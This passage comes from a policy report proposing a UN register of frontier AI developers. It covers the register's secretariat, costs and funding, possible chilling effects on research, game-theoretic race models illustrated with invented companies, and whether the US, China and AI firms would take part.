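No proposal made since 2013 describes how an office would process a filing. The arrangement below, which takes parts from older registers, could work.

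**National contact points** would collect declarations, check them against company records and forward them. A company could file directly if its government had not named a contact point or had not forwarded its filing within 20 working days.

The secretariat would have eight people: a head, two officers for entries, an analyst for outside sources, a technical officer, a lawyer, a security engineer and an administrator. They would publish a yearly report with the number of developers in each country, overdue entries, governments that had sent nothing, and disputes. The report should also give the share of emergency phone numbers that someone answered when the secretariat called.

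**A technical group** of 20 experts would review the threshold once a year. Half could come from national institutes and half from universities, under conflict-of-interest rules like the Scientific Panel's. Employees of listed developers could give evidence but not vote. Any change should take effect six months after its announcement, so that Pellworm would know which threshold applied before renting chips for a training run.

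Three reviewers from outside the secretariat would handle disputed entries. They could decide only what an entry should say, and could not fine the company, remove it from the register or comment on its research.

The register would have three levels of access. Anyone could read the public fields, named officials could also see the government fields, and only the secretariat would see drafts and correspondence. If each of the UN's 193 members had three authorised officials, 579 people could look up the mobile number of Pellworm's head of security. The system should therefore record every search and let each company see which governments had looked at its entry.

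The most likely attack is probably a false correction to an entry. A criminal who persuaded the secretariat to change Pellworm's emergency number would receive the next warning a government sent to Pellworm, and could reply with his own instructions. The secretariat should confirm every change by calling the old number or the deputy.

### One entry, from filing to correction

Pellworm's head of security fills in the form and gets an automatic receipt. The receipt counts as registration under national law, so a slow office cannot delay a training run. A week later, after confirming the company number and address, the national contact point sends the form to the secretariat.

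An officer there searches for duplicates and calls Pellworm's emergency number at 3 a.m. Pellworm time, but reaches a recorded message about office hours. The company sets up a duty line, and an engineer answers the second call. The secretariat then sends the draft to Pellworm and its government, which have ten days to object. Neither objects, and the public part appears about five weeks after filing, with each fact marked as declared by the company.

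Seven months later, Brackwater Systems, the other invented company, buys both founders' stakes of 27 per cent. A journalist asks why the register does not show Pellworm as a subsidiary. Pellworm replies that the founders keep their votes until March, when the sale becomes final. The secretariat marks the ownership field "disputed" the same day and passes the case to the reviewers, who ask for the sale agreement.

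They decide within 30 days that Pellworm is right about control but should have reported the sale. The corrected entry shows that Brackwater holds 54 per cent of the shares and will gain control in March. The earlier version stays available with its dates, because an investigator may need to know who controlled the company at a particular time.

### Staff and cost

Entries would take up surprisingly little of the staff's time. Assume 50 developers that each confirm their details twice a year, 15 new entries, 193 national returns, and a test call every three months to each of 243 developers and contact points. At a day and a half for each confirmation, five days for a new entry, half a day for a return and half an hour for a call, the work comes to

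150 + 75 + 97 + 61 = 383 working days,

or just under two people at 210 days a year. The other six posts are for management, technical advice, disputes and security.

A comparison with the Biological Weapons Convention's support unit gives a higher staffing figure. The unit's four staff handled 113 declarations in the record year, or about 28 each. At that rate, 100 confirmations and 193 national returns would need ten people. But most countries would only have to state in one sentence that they have no AI developer, and the biological unit also does other work, so eight seems reasonable. The UN's arms register is harder to compare because UNODA runs it alongside much other disarmament work.

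The best guide to the cost of a post is the Secretary-General's request for ODET. He asked for $3,436,900 in 2026 to cover 16 posts, travel, consultants and equipment, or about $215,000 a post. Most of the other prices come from the same ACABQ report.

| Item | How the figure arises | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Secretariat | 8 posts × $215,000 | $1,720,000 |
| Travel for the technical group | 20 trips × $3,270, the average for a UN group on data governance | $65,000 |
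| Interpretation and rooms | The sum requested for that same group | $20,000 |
| Yearly report | 8,500 words in six languages | $25,000 |
| Secure system and outside testing | An assumption | $400,000 |
| **Total** | | **$2,230,000** |

The security figure is the weakest. If the real cost were three times as high, the total would be about $3 million.

A round-the-clock duty desk would cost much more than its usefulness justifies. A year has 8,760 hours and one person works about 1,680 of them, so keeping one seat filled would take 5.2 people and cost about $1.1 million a year. Governments can look up a developer's phone number in the register and call the developer themselves.

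Inspection would cost more again. The IAEA's safeguards work cost roughly €150 million a year in the early 2020s and covered about 1,300 sites, or some €115,000 a site. If each of the 50 developers had two data centres and inspecting one cost as much as the nuclear average, the bill would be

100 × €115,000 = €11.5 million,

which is about five times the cost of the register. The comparison is very rough, since the IAEA spends far more on a large reprocessing plant than on a small research reactor.

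### Who would pay?

In principle, the regular budget could cover the register's $2.2 million cost. The Assembly approved $3.45 billion for 2026, according to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*, so the register would use about 0.06 per cent. The United States, which pays 22 per cent of the regular budget, would contribute about $490,000. But the Assembly also examines small mandates closely. In late 2024 its budget committee considered five disarmament decisions, including one on a scientific panel on nuclear war, that would together cost nearly $800,000, according to a UN account of the meeting.

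The UN's more immediate problem in 2026 was a shortage of cash. On 1 July its controller warned that money for the regular budget would run out by the end of August unless members paid more, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026). The Assembly had just begun a four-year trial suspension of a rule that made the UN credit members with unspent funds it had never received. Without that change, the UN would have had to return $420 million in January 2027.

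The United States paid $725 million in September, which eased the shortage. Members still owed $1.46 billion to the regular budget, and one country owed over 90 per cent of that, according to Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026). allAfrica's *'Need for UN Has Never Been Greater,' UN Chief Says* (2026) reported that in October Guterres proposed a slightly smaller budget for 2027 and said the Secretariat had already lost 3,116 posts. The United States wants much deeper cuts, and a State Department spokesman said the aim was "to have the United Nations doing less", according to IANS's *US seeks $1 billion UN budget cut, 4,000 posts* (2026).

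A resolution creating the register would probably require the Secretary-General to run it within existing resources, as the Scientific Panel's resolution did. In practice, someone at ODET would work on it for part of each week, which might be enough time to copy public lists but not to test telephone numbers or run a secure system.

Donations could fill some of the gap. ODET's predecessor raised $5.27 million between January 2021 and November 2024, or about $1.4 million a year, and 62 per cent of it came from the EU and one American foundation. The register would need more than that every year, and if it relied as heavily on two donors, losing either would leave it short of money. AI companies could easily afford to make up the difference, but they should not be able to choose how much to give the office that checks their entries.

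Chidambaram proposed a tax on profit-making AI organisations to fund his UN body and compensate for the jobs that AI replaces. He gave no rate and no estimate of what it would raise. He named two obstacles. Somebody would have to distinguish AI that replaces workers from AI that helps them, and national governments would have to agree to take part. The second is more serious, because a UN body has no power to tax.

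The tax would also raise far more than a register could use. If the companies it covered had combined revenue of $100 billion, a 1 per cent tax would raise $1 billion, enough to run the register for about 450 years. Chidambaram intended the tax for a larger purpose, since he thought the UN should be at least as rich as the richest country.

A flat filing fee would be simpler. Fifty developers paying $45,000 each would cover the whole cost, and the fee would be about 0.02 per cent of the roughly $200 million that Pellworm spends each year. Governments could collect the fee from their own developers, as New York plans to do for its own scheme, and pass it on. Universities could pay less. An unpaid fee should be treated as an ordinary debt and should not affect the entry in the register, because removing companies for not paying would remove the ones that governments might most want to find.

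## Can a register record research without restricting it?

An identification-only register would not legally restrict research, but it could still hinder some of it. The paperwork might burden small groups, and researchers might avoid anything that would put them on the list. A later government might use the list for licensing or sanctions, or laboratories might move to countries that don't participate. Some game theorists have the opposite worry, that showing rivals how close they are would make them work faster and less carefully.

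The best evidence on how registration affects research comes from the American rules on dangerous pathogens and toxins, which require laboratories to register if they handle any listed as "select agents".

### Anthrax and Ebola research after 2002

*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) compared published research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the two laws tightened these rules. The control was research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium that the rules do not cover.

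The field grew after 2002. Scientists published more papers each year, newcomers joined at a faster rate, and more organisations worked together. The work did not become concentrated in a few large institutions, as it might have if paperwork had driven out the small ones. But authors also came and went faster than before, which did not happen in research on the control bacterium. Anthrax researchers published an average of 17 papers per $1 million of funding before 2002 and three afterwards, according to The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* reports that the cost of a paper rose two- to fivefold for select-agent research generally, and that the laws also restricted international collaboration.

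The fall from 17 to three is poor evidence of how much registration alone would hinder research. Biodefence funding rose steeply after someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and senators in 2001. If funding rises tenfold and the number of papers only doubles, papers per dollar fall by 80 per cent even with no new rules. Besides registration, the laws covered inventories, transfers and the physical security of buildings (Virtual Biosecurity Center, *Efforts of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*). Locks, guards and background checks cost much more than filling in a registration form. Some agencies, including the Department of Defense, then added stricter rules of their own (*The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress*).

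New York's AI scheme is too new for anyone to know how much of a burden registration is for developers. Its officials could ask the first companies that file how many hours they spent on it.

Until then, only a rough estimate is possible. Suppose that filing and updating an entry takes seven working days a year. Pellworm's 300 staff work about 63,000 days a year between them, so this would take roughly 0.01 per cent of their time. For a two-person start-up the share would be 1.7 per cent, and a flat fee of $45,000 might put it out of business. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would exempt nearly all groups of that size. But a university team that had borrowed enough chips to cross the threshold would struggle to staff an emergency telephone at night. It could give the number of the campus security desk, provided that the staff there knew which team member to call.

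### Would researchers avoid the list?

Select-agent rules apply to particular organisms, so a biologist can avoid them by studying a harmless relative instead, which may be a loss to research. *Pathogen Security* recounts a warning by Arturo Casadevall and David Relman that the rules could hinder research on countermeasures and leave society more vulnerable to the listed diseases. The growth in papers and newcomers after 2002 suggests that money outweighed any deterrent effect, though it doesn't show how many more scientists would have joined under lighter rules.

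A compute threshold applies to the size of a training run, whatever its subject, so a developer would avoid it by training a smaller model. Some French companies similarly stop hiring at 49 employees because many labour rules begin at 50. Pellworm would have to give up 72 per cent of its planned computing to get below 10²⁵ FLOP, which no sensible company would do to avoid a one-page form. But a developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP might well trim it by 5 per cent, and the register would lose an entry while the research hardly changed.

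Avoidance of this kind would be visible because training runs would cluster just below the threshold. Researchers could already look for a cluster below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, but they would have to allow for the fact that EU law imposes much heavier duties above that threshold than a register would.

A developer's willingness to be listed probably depends less on the form than on how it expects governments to use the list later.

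### From a list to a licence

The history of select agents gives some reason to doubt that a register would only record research. In 1996 Congress told the health department to list the agents and to set rules for transferring them and training the people who worked with them (*Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*). The USA PATRIOT Act, passed within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulated possession of the agents for the first time. It barred "restricted persons" from working with them, including foreigners from designated countries and Americans with criminal records, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0*. The National Academies add that restricted persons may not ship or receive the agents either. Another law tightened the rules in June 2002.

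Within six years, a list that had mainly governed shipments came to determine who could work in the field. The list did not begin as a pure register, since the 1996 rules already restricted what laboratories could do, but the case shows how easily legislators can reuse a list after an attack. Congress would have found it harder to act in seven weeks if officials had first had to decide which organisms were dangerous.

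Several of the proposals for an international AI body give it the power to stop research from the start, so developers have reason to expect that a register would be used the same way. But governments don't need a register to punish companies they already know. The United States put the Chinese developer Zhipu on its export blacklist in January 2025 without a UN list. A register would help a sanctions office far more with a company like Pellworm, because the office would otherwise have to find out the company's owners, sites and computing capacity itself. The risk of misuse therefore falls mainly on obscure developers, who are also the developers a register would reveal most about.

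Some people would welcome the expansion. If a frontier model caused a disaster, a government that wanted to license developers could start sooner if it already had a register. Pellworm could still fairly complain that it had filed on the understanding that nobody would use its entry for licensing.

### Moving abroad

Laboratories sometimes move because of national rules. In 2001 the stem-cell scientist Roger Pedersen left San Francisco for Cambridge, England, while the US government was deciding whether to pay for research on human embryos. His case differs from that of a researcher listed on a register, though, because he stood to lose his funding and a register would not take anything away.

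Moving would make no financial sense for Pellworm. At the salaries assumed earlier, seven days of staff time and a $45,000 fee come to about $62,000 a year. If relocation cost $50,000 per employee, the company would spend $15 million and need more than 240 years to recover it. The calculation would be different for a company that expected the register to lead to licensing.

It would be cheaper for Pellworm to move only its legal headquarters to a country outside the scheme and leave its engineers where they are. Shipowners have long registered vessels in countries where they do no other business, and Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than two-fifths of the world's shipping tonnage. To prevent companies from avoiding the AI register in this way, national laws could require them to file wherever their training staff work, their chips are located or their models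 are on sale. Pellworm might then have to file in three countries, so those countries should accept one another's forms.

### How a register could speed up a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a contest between teams that are each trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which chance sets somewhere between zero and a maximum called µ. Each then chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so

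score = capability − safety,

and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety is *s*, its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that Pellworm and Brackwater Systems are rivals in such a race, with µ = 2 and *e* = 1.

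If neither company knows even its own capability, both take complete precautions. Suppose Pellworm alone cut its safety from 1 to 0.9. Its chance of winning would rise from 50 to about 54.9 per cent, but its chance of winning without a disaster would fall from 50 to 49.4 per cent (0.9 × 54.9). Neither company gains by cutting safety, so the risk of disaster is zero.

Now suppose each company knows its own capability but not its rival's. In equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its choice alone, a company with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/2. To see why, assume that Brackwater follows this rule. Its score is then half its capability, and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If Pellworm aims for a score of *k*, it beats Brackwater with probability *k* and has *x* − *k* left for safety. Its chance of winning without a disaster is

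*k*(*x* − *k*),

which is highest when *k* is half of *x*. With a capability of 1.6, Pellworm chooses a safety level of 0.8. If it wins, the risk of disaster is 20 per cent.

In the final case, both companies know both capabilities, and Brackwater's is 1.5. Losing is worth nothing to Brackwater, so it would accept almost any risk to win. It could raise its score to almost 1.5 by dropping nearly all its precautions. Pellworm must therefore keep its own score at 1.5 to stay ahead. That leaves only 0.1 for safety, so Pellworm wins with a 90 per cent risk of disaster.

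If Brackwater's capability were only 0.4, the same knowledge would make the race safe. Pellworm could take complete precautions, score 0.6 and still win.

| What the companies know | Risk if capabilities are 1.6 and 1.5 | Risk if they are 1.6 and 0.4 | Average over all possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 20% | 20% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 90% | 0% | 42% |

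Learning about a rival raises the risk of disaster when the two are close and lowers it when they are far apart. With these numbers the increase outweighs the decrease, and the average risk rises from a third to five-twelfths. The figures only illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

Sharing information can also lower the risk. If µ is 1 and enmity is 0.5, the same formulas give an average risk of 56 per cent when each company knows only its own capability and 42 per cent when each also knows the other's. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged such cases, and suggested encouraging teams to share information when capability and enmity are both low. They also noted that secrecy can undermine the trust that rivals would need to agree to slow down.

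In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck, so that the team with the lower score sometimes wins. They called how strongly score determines victory "decisiveness". In their main numerical example, full knowledge of both sides' capabilities is the more dangerous condition only when decisiveness is above 6. At 6, a lead of 0.1 gives the leader about a 65 per cent chance of winning. Below 6, a team gains too little from cutting corners, and the benefit of discovering large gaps outweighs the harm from discovering small ones. They admit that decisiveness is difficult to measure, so nobody can yet say whether it is above 6 for frontier AI.

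### What rivals would learn from an entry

Names, contact details and staff numbers would tell a rival little about capability as these models define it.

Computing capacity is more sensitive. Suppose Pellworm can perform 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations a year and Brackwater 1.5 × 10²⁶. If both published exact figures, each would learn that they were nearly level, which is the dangerous case in the 2013 model. If the register gave only a range of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷, Pellworm would know only that Brackwater had between three-quarters of its own capacity and nearly eight times as much. A company with a hundredth of their capacity would appear in a much lower range, and everyone would see that it was far behind. Broad ranges therefore reveal the large gaps, which are fairly safe to know about, and hide most of the small ones, although two companies in the same range still learn that neither is hopelessly behind.

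Capacity is only part of capability, since a company may also have better methods or a model that nobody outside the company has seen. A rival would learn more from the results of internal tests, but an identification-only register would not collect them.

### When knowing more calms a race

The strongest reply to Armstrong and colleagues is that rivals who don't know each other's progress still guess at it, and may guess too high. American scientists built the atomic bomb partly because they feared a German one, and Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

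Emery-Xu and colleagues also describe the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union might have hundreds as early as 1959. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviet Union had four missiles, while they had 40.

The example is less comforting than it seems, because the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. Accurate information came too late to stop the build-up, or perhaps American leaders had other reasons for it by then. Accurate information can also encourage a build-up. The Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 was public and genuine, and it led President Eisenhower to speed up an American programme that he had allowed to drift.

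Two recent models show how openness might help companies that would like to slow down together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) models two companies that can each develop at any speed up to a maximum, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower pace. If the danger is moderate, both may hold back to that pace as long as each can see promptly when the other exceeds it. If safety research moves at half the maximum speed and a company can hide its progress for six months, racing in secret gives it a lead of three months' full-speed work before its rival can respond. Beyond a certain delay, cheating becomes worthwhile and the companies stop holding back. If the danger is low enough, both race even when they can see each other's progress.

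An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), complicates this. It models two companies that cannot start again once they stop, and neither is sure that its rival would ever stop. With better monitoring, a company loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. When trust is moderate, a partial improvement in monitoring can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop at once, and only a further improvement restores it.

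An identification-only register would help very little in either model, because the companies need to observe each other's internal progress, and a list they update twice a year would not show it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest having outside evaluators work inside the companies, which would be far more intrusive.

There is little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a race in pairs, choosing each round between a safe step and an unsafe one that moved them 50% further. Neither preregistered hypothesis was supported. In a later, exploratory analysis, players chose the unsafe step more often after their opponent had done so, and more often when they were behind. This fits the idea that seeing a close rival take risks leads people to take risks too, but the effect of race position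 was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Every pair also had the same information, so the experiment cannot show what would happen if players knew less.

Evidence on three points would settle the matter for AI: how much a small lead is worth, how close the leading developers are, and whether they now overestimate one another. The last is the easiest to study. Researchers could ask developers in confidence to estimate their rivals' computing capacity, then compare the answers with the true figures. If most guesses were far too high, publishing capacity ranges would probably calm the race. Information about the technology may also matter, although a register entry would not resolve doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a model in which states race harder when they are certain that it is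 possible, and moderate doubt makes a pause more attractive.

### Safeguards and what they cost

Broad ranges are the easiest protection against a race, but they make the register a poor source of early warning. If Pellworm's capacity grew fourfold a year, it would take about 18 months to move from 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations into the next range, and governments would see no change until then. Totals would also be imprecise, since five companies in that range might have anything from 5 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁷ operations a year between them. Ranges that each spanned a factor of three would be more informative but would also reveal more of the close races.

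Delayed publication would protect a company's current plans. With the same fourfold growth, a capacity figure published a year late would be a quarter of the true amount. Historians and economists could still use it, but it would do little to correct a government's exaggerated fear of a rival. The delay should not apply to names and contact details, since a government dealing with an incident needs them at once.

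A legal ban could forbid governments to use an entry as grounds for refusing a licence, imposing a sanction or blocking an export. This would address what developers fear most, but a strict ban would also stop governments from using the register to identify the organisations that later rules would cover, which is one of its main uses. A narrower ban might let officials use the register to find out whom a new law applied to, but require them to prove any breach from other evidence. Each country would have to put the ban into its own law. Nobody could enforce it for the public part of an entry, because a sanctions office could read that part like anyone else.

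Legislators can also remove such a bar when they are frightened. Congress suspended the legal protection for the secrecy of American census returns in 1942, and the next year the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in Washington, D.C. Information is therefore safest if the register never collects it.

An expiry clause would close the register after, say, five years unless governments voted to renew it. They would have to show by then that it had been useful. But as the date approached, companies might neglect their entries, good staff would look for other jobs, and the emergency phone numbers could be out of date when somebody needed one. Renewal may also become a formality. Congress gave 16 surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act an expiry date, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. A clause tied to misuse might work better,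 automatically ending the duty to file in any country that made an entry a condition of training a model. A government determined to license its developers could still pass a separate law to collect the same facts.

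## Would governments and companies take part?

Many governments would probably join a UN register of frontier developers, but very few of those developers are based in their countries. The United States and China, where most of the developers are based, preferred in late 2026 to deal with each other. Some large companies have promised to disclose more about their models and might file on their own. Neither of the two international declarations on frontier AI from that autumn mentions a register, so the best guide to participation is what governments and companies accepted on related matters.

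### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026 President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a short joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

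Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Secretary-General Guterres welcomed the appeal and encouraged experts from frontier laboratories to engage with the UN's Scientific Panel (WAM, 2026). But the Call is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out. A register would suit the proposed institution quite well, because to convene states about a dangerous model, it would need to know who built the model and whom to contact.

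The launch list has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. The countries include Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China or Britain. Press reports disagree about whether France signed, but it is not on the official list, and Ursula von der Leyen's signature as President of the Commission does not commit the French government. Anthony Albanese of Australia was on the list two days after his office heard about the Medicare intrusion, though he may well have agreed to sign before that.

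The United States and China have both been willing to sign international statements on AI. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023. The declaration supported "increased transparency by private actors developing frontier AI capabilities", as BusinessLIVE (2023) reported. In February 2025 China was one of 61 signatories of a summit statement in Paris on open and ethical AI, but the United States and Britain did not sign, according to *Paryžiaus viršūnių susitikime dėl DI raginama kurti atvirą ir etišką dirbtinį intelektą*, published by the Lithuanian news site tv3.lt.

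### The United States

The American government objects mainly to the UN having a role. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the Scientific Panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. Washington has complained about ceding authority to international bodies, but it opposed the Panel's members even though the Panel takes no authority from it. It might therefore also oppose an identification-only register, which would take none either.

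Within the United States, the Trump administration prefers voluntary promises. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's preferred name for AI. The accord, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police", covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and has no legal force. An auditor has to learn far more about a company than its owners and telephone number, so the companies that signed could hardly object to giving those details to a register, though they could still object to the UN collecting them.

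Trump's statements have shifted. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 20 November, after returning from a meeting with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, he told reporters that they would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. The phrase "the two of us" is discouraging for a UN register because it suggests an arrangement between the two countries alone.

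Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure the Panel's creation, thinks any UN role beyond blunt discussion depends on convincing the American government. He called this "an extremely uphill task" in an interview for Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026). He also noted that member states can introduce a General Assembly resolution at any time. The vote on the Panel suggests that a resolution creating a register could pass easily without American support, but the register would then omit the United States, the country with the most to declare.

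### China

China is much friendlier to the UN. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it supported discussions within the UN about an international institution to govern AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, possibly based in Shanghai. China also voted for the Scientific Panel's members in 2026. Yet it was not on the launch list of a Call for the UN to explore something very close to what China had said it supported. Perhaps it disliked the demand for mandatory testing and outside evaluators, or did not want to join an initiative led by two NATO members.

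China also risks less by supporting a UN institution than by sending it information about Chinese laboratories. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. If a Chinese developer's entry showed that it rented chips abroad, American officials would know where to apply the new rules. China might therefore agree to supply names and a contact office, which would be enough for the register's most modest use, while withholding computing capacity and data centre locations.

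### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China are meanwhile setting up a small bilateral arrangement. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported in September that their negotiators had discussed AI during trade consultations. At the White House later that week, Trump and Xi agreed to a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026; Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

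Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out the American aims on 10 November. He expected the United States and China to exchange good practice in testing models before release, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November fell short of these aims. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough and predicted more tension over chips.

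The incident channel gives the United States and China less reason to join a register, because each will already know whom to call in the other's government. It doesn't help Australia, where an American company's agent had entered the Medicare portal. The countries that most need the contact details are therefore mostly those with no developers to declare. The United States and China could give the UN the phone number of the office that already runs their channel. Other governments would then at least know whom to call first, and neither country would have to disclose anything about any company.

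### What the companies have accepted

The heads of frontier companies have warned publicly of the dangers of their products. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea but did not help work out the details, Stokel-Walker reports. On 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council, and the Associated Press reported that they described AI as a possible risk to everyone.

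Two days before that briefing, Oweke complained that technology companies kept urging governments to act together but had "failed to show up in any meaningful ways" when the UN discussed AI. This is slightly harsh, since the ITU's new commission on AI has more than 40 founding members, including people from Anthropic, Cohere, Google and Microsoft. But a company can use a seat on a commission to influence the rules without disclosing anything about itself.

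Support for common standards is poor evidence that a company would register. A standard binds competitors too, and a large company can usually meet it more cheaply than a small one, whereas disclosure requires the company to give something up. The best evidence on disclosure is the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a declaration that President Emmanuel Macron of France organised on 9 November.

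The developers who signed the declaration "commit to disclose model capabilities, limitations, and known risks", but it specifies no recipient, form or deadline. The promise to support independent evaluation is weaker, since it applies only where "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices and arrangements. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive test findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test methods, risk assessments and results. They will share information about serious incidents and explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help.

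The French text of the joint declaration lists verification among the subjects that urgently need results, alongside transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The version in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) leaves verification out. Nothing shows who wanted the word added or removed, but independent verification is what the industry has resisted most consistently, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026).

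These promises mostly concern models, so a company could keep all of them without naming its owners or responsible officer, or saying how much computing power it controls. But it would look odd if a company that had promised to reveal the known risks of its models refused to give basic details such as a telephone number.

The lists of signatories also differ. Canada lists six countries, ten companies and four civil-society bodies, and notes that the list is changing. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI and the civil-society bodies. These differences arose within about a day in lists of only about 20 names, which suggests that a register of developers would need active maintenance.

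Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are on both lists. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed the declaration. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reported that the French group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power. It has no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Japan's prime minister said after the meeting that states could take different approaches to overseeing models.

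### How many developers would a register reach?

There is no official list of frontier developers, so the test below uses 12 well-known developers of general-purpose models and assigns each to the country where its parent company is headquartered.

| Home state | Developers | On the Call's launch list? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | No |
| China | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Xiaomi, Zhipu | No |
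| France | Mistral AI | No |
| Canada | Cohere | Yes |

If only the 20 countries that signed the Call required their developers to file, the register would contain one of the 12 developers, Cohere. Choosing a different list would change the figure only a little. Adding Microsoft and Amazon would make it one of 14, and adding a laboratory in the United Arab Emirates would make it two of 13.

The European Union could reach many more because its AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model there, wherever the company is based. All 12 would have to notify the Commission if they each offered a model above 10²⁵ FLOP in Europe. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That gives it strong leverage over the five American companies, Mistral and Cohere, which all want European customers. It also has some leverage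 over Alibaba, which runs shopping and cloud services in Europe, and Xiaomi, which sells millions of phones there. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu have much less to lose, particularly when they publish models for anyone to download, so the EU could realistically reach about nine of the 12.

Even that figure assumes that every company's model exceeds the threshold. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of December 2024 used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the usual formula its training took

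6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

or a third of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek's newer models may have crossed it, but V3 was already among the best open models in the world when it came out. EU law would also miss a developer that kept its best model for internal use.

| Who takes part | Developers reached, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| The Call's signatory states | 1 |
| Companies that signed the Paris Call, filing directly | 4 |
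| Companies that signed the White House accord, filing directly | 5 |
| The Call's states and the United States | 6 |
| The Call's states and China | 6 |
| The EU, using its power over sellers | About 9; 12 on paper |
| The Call's states, the United States and China | 11 |
| The same, and France | 12 |

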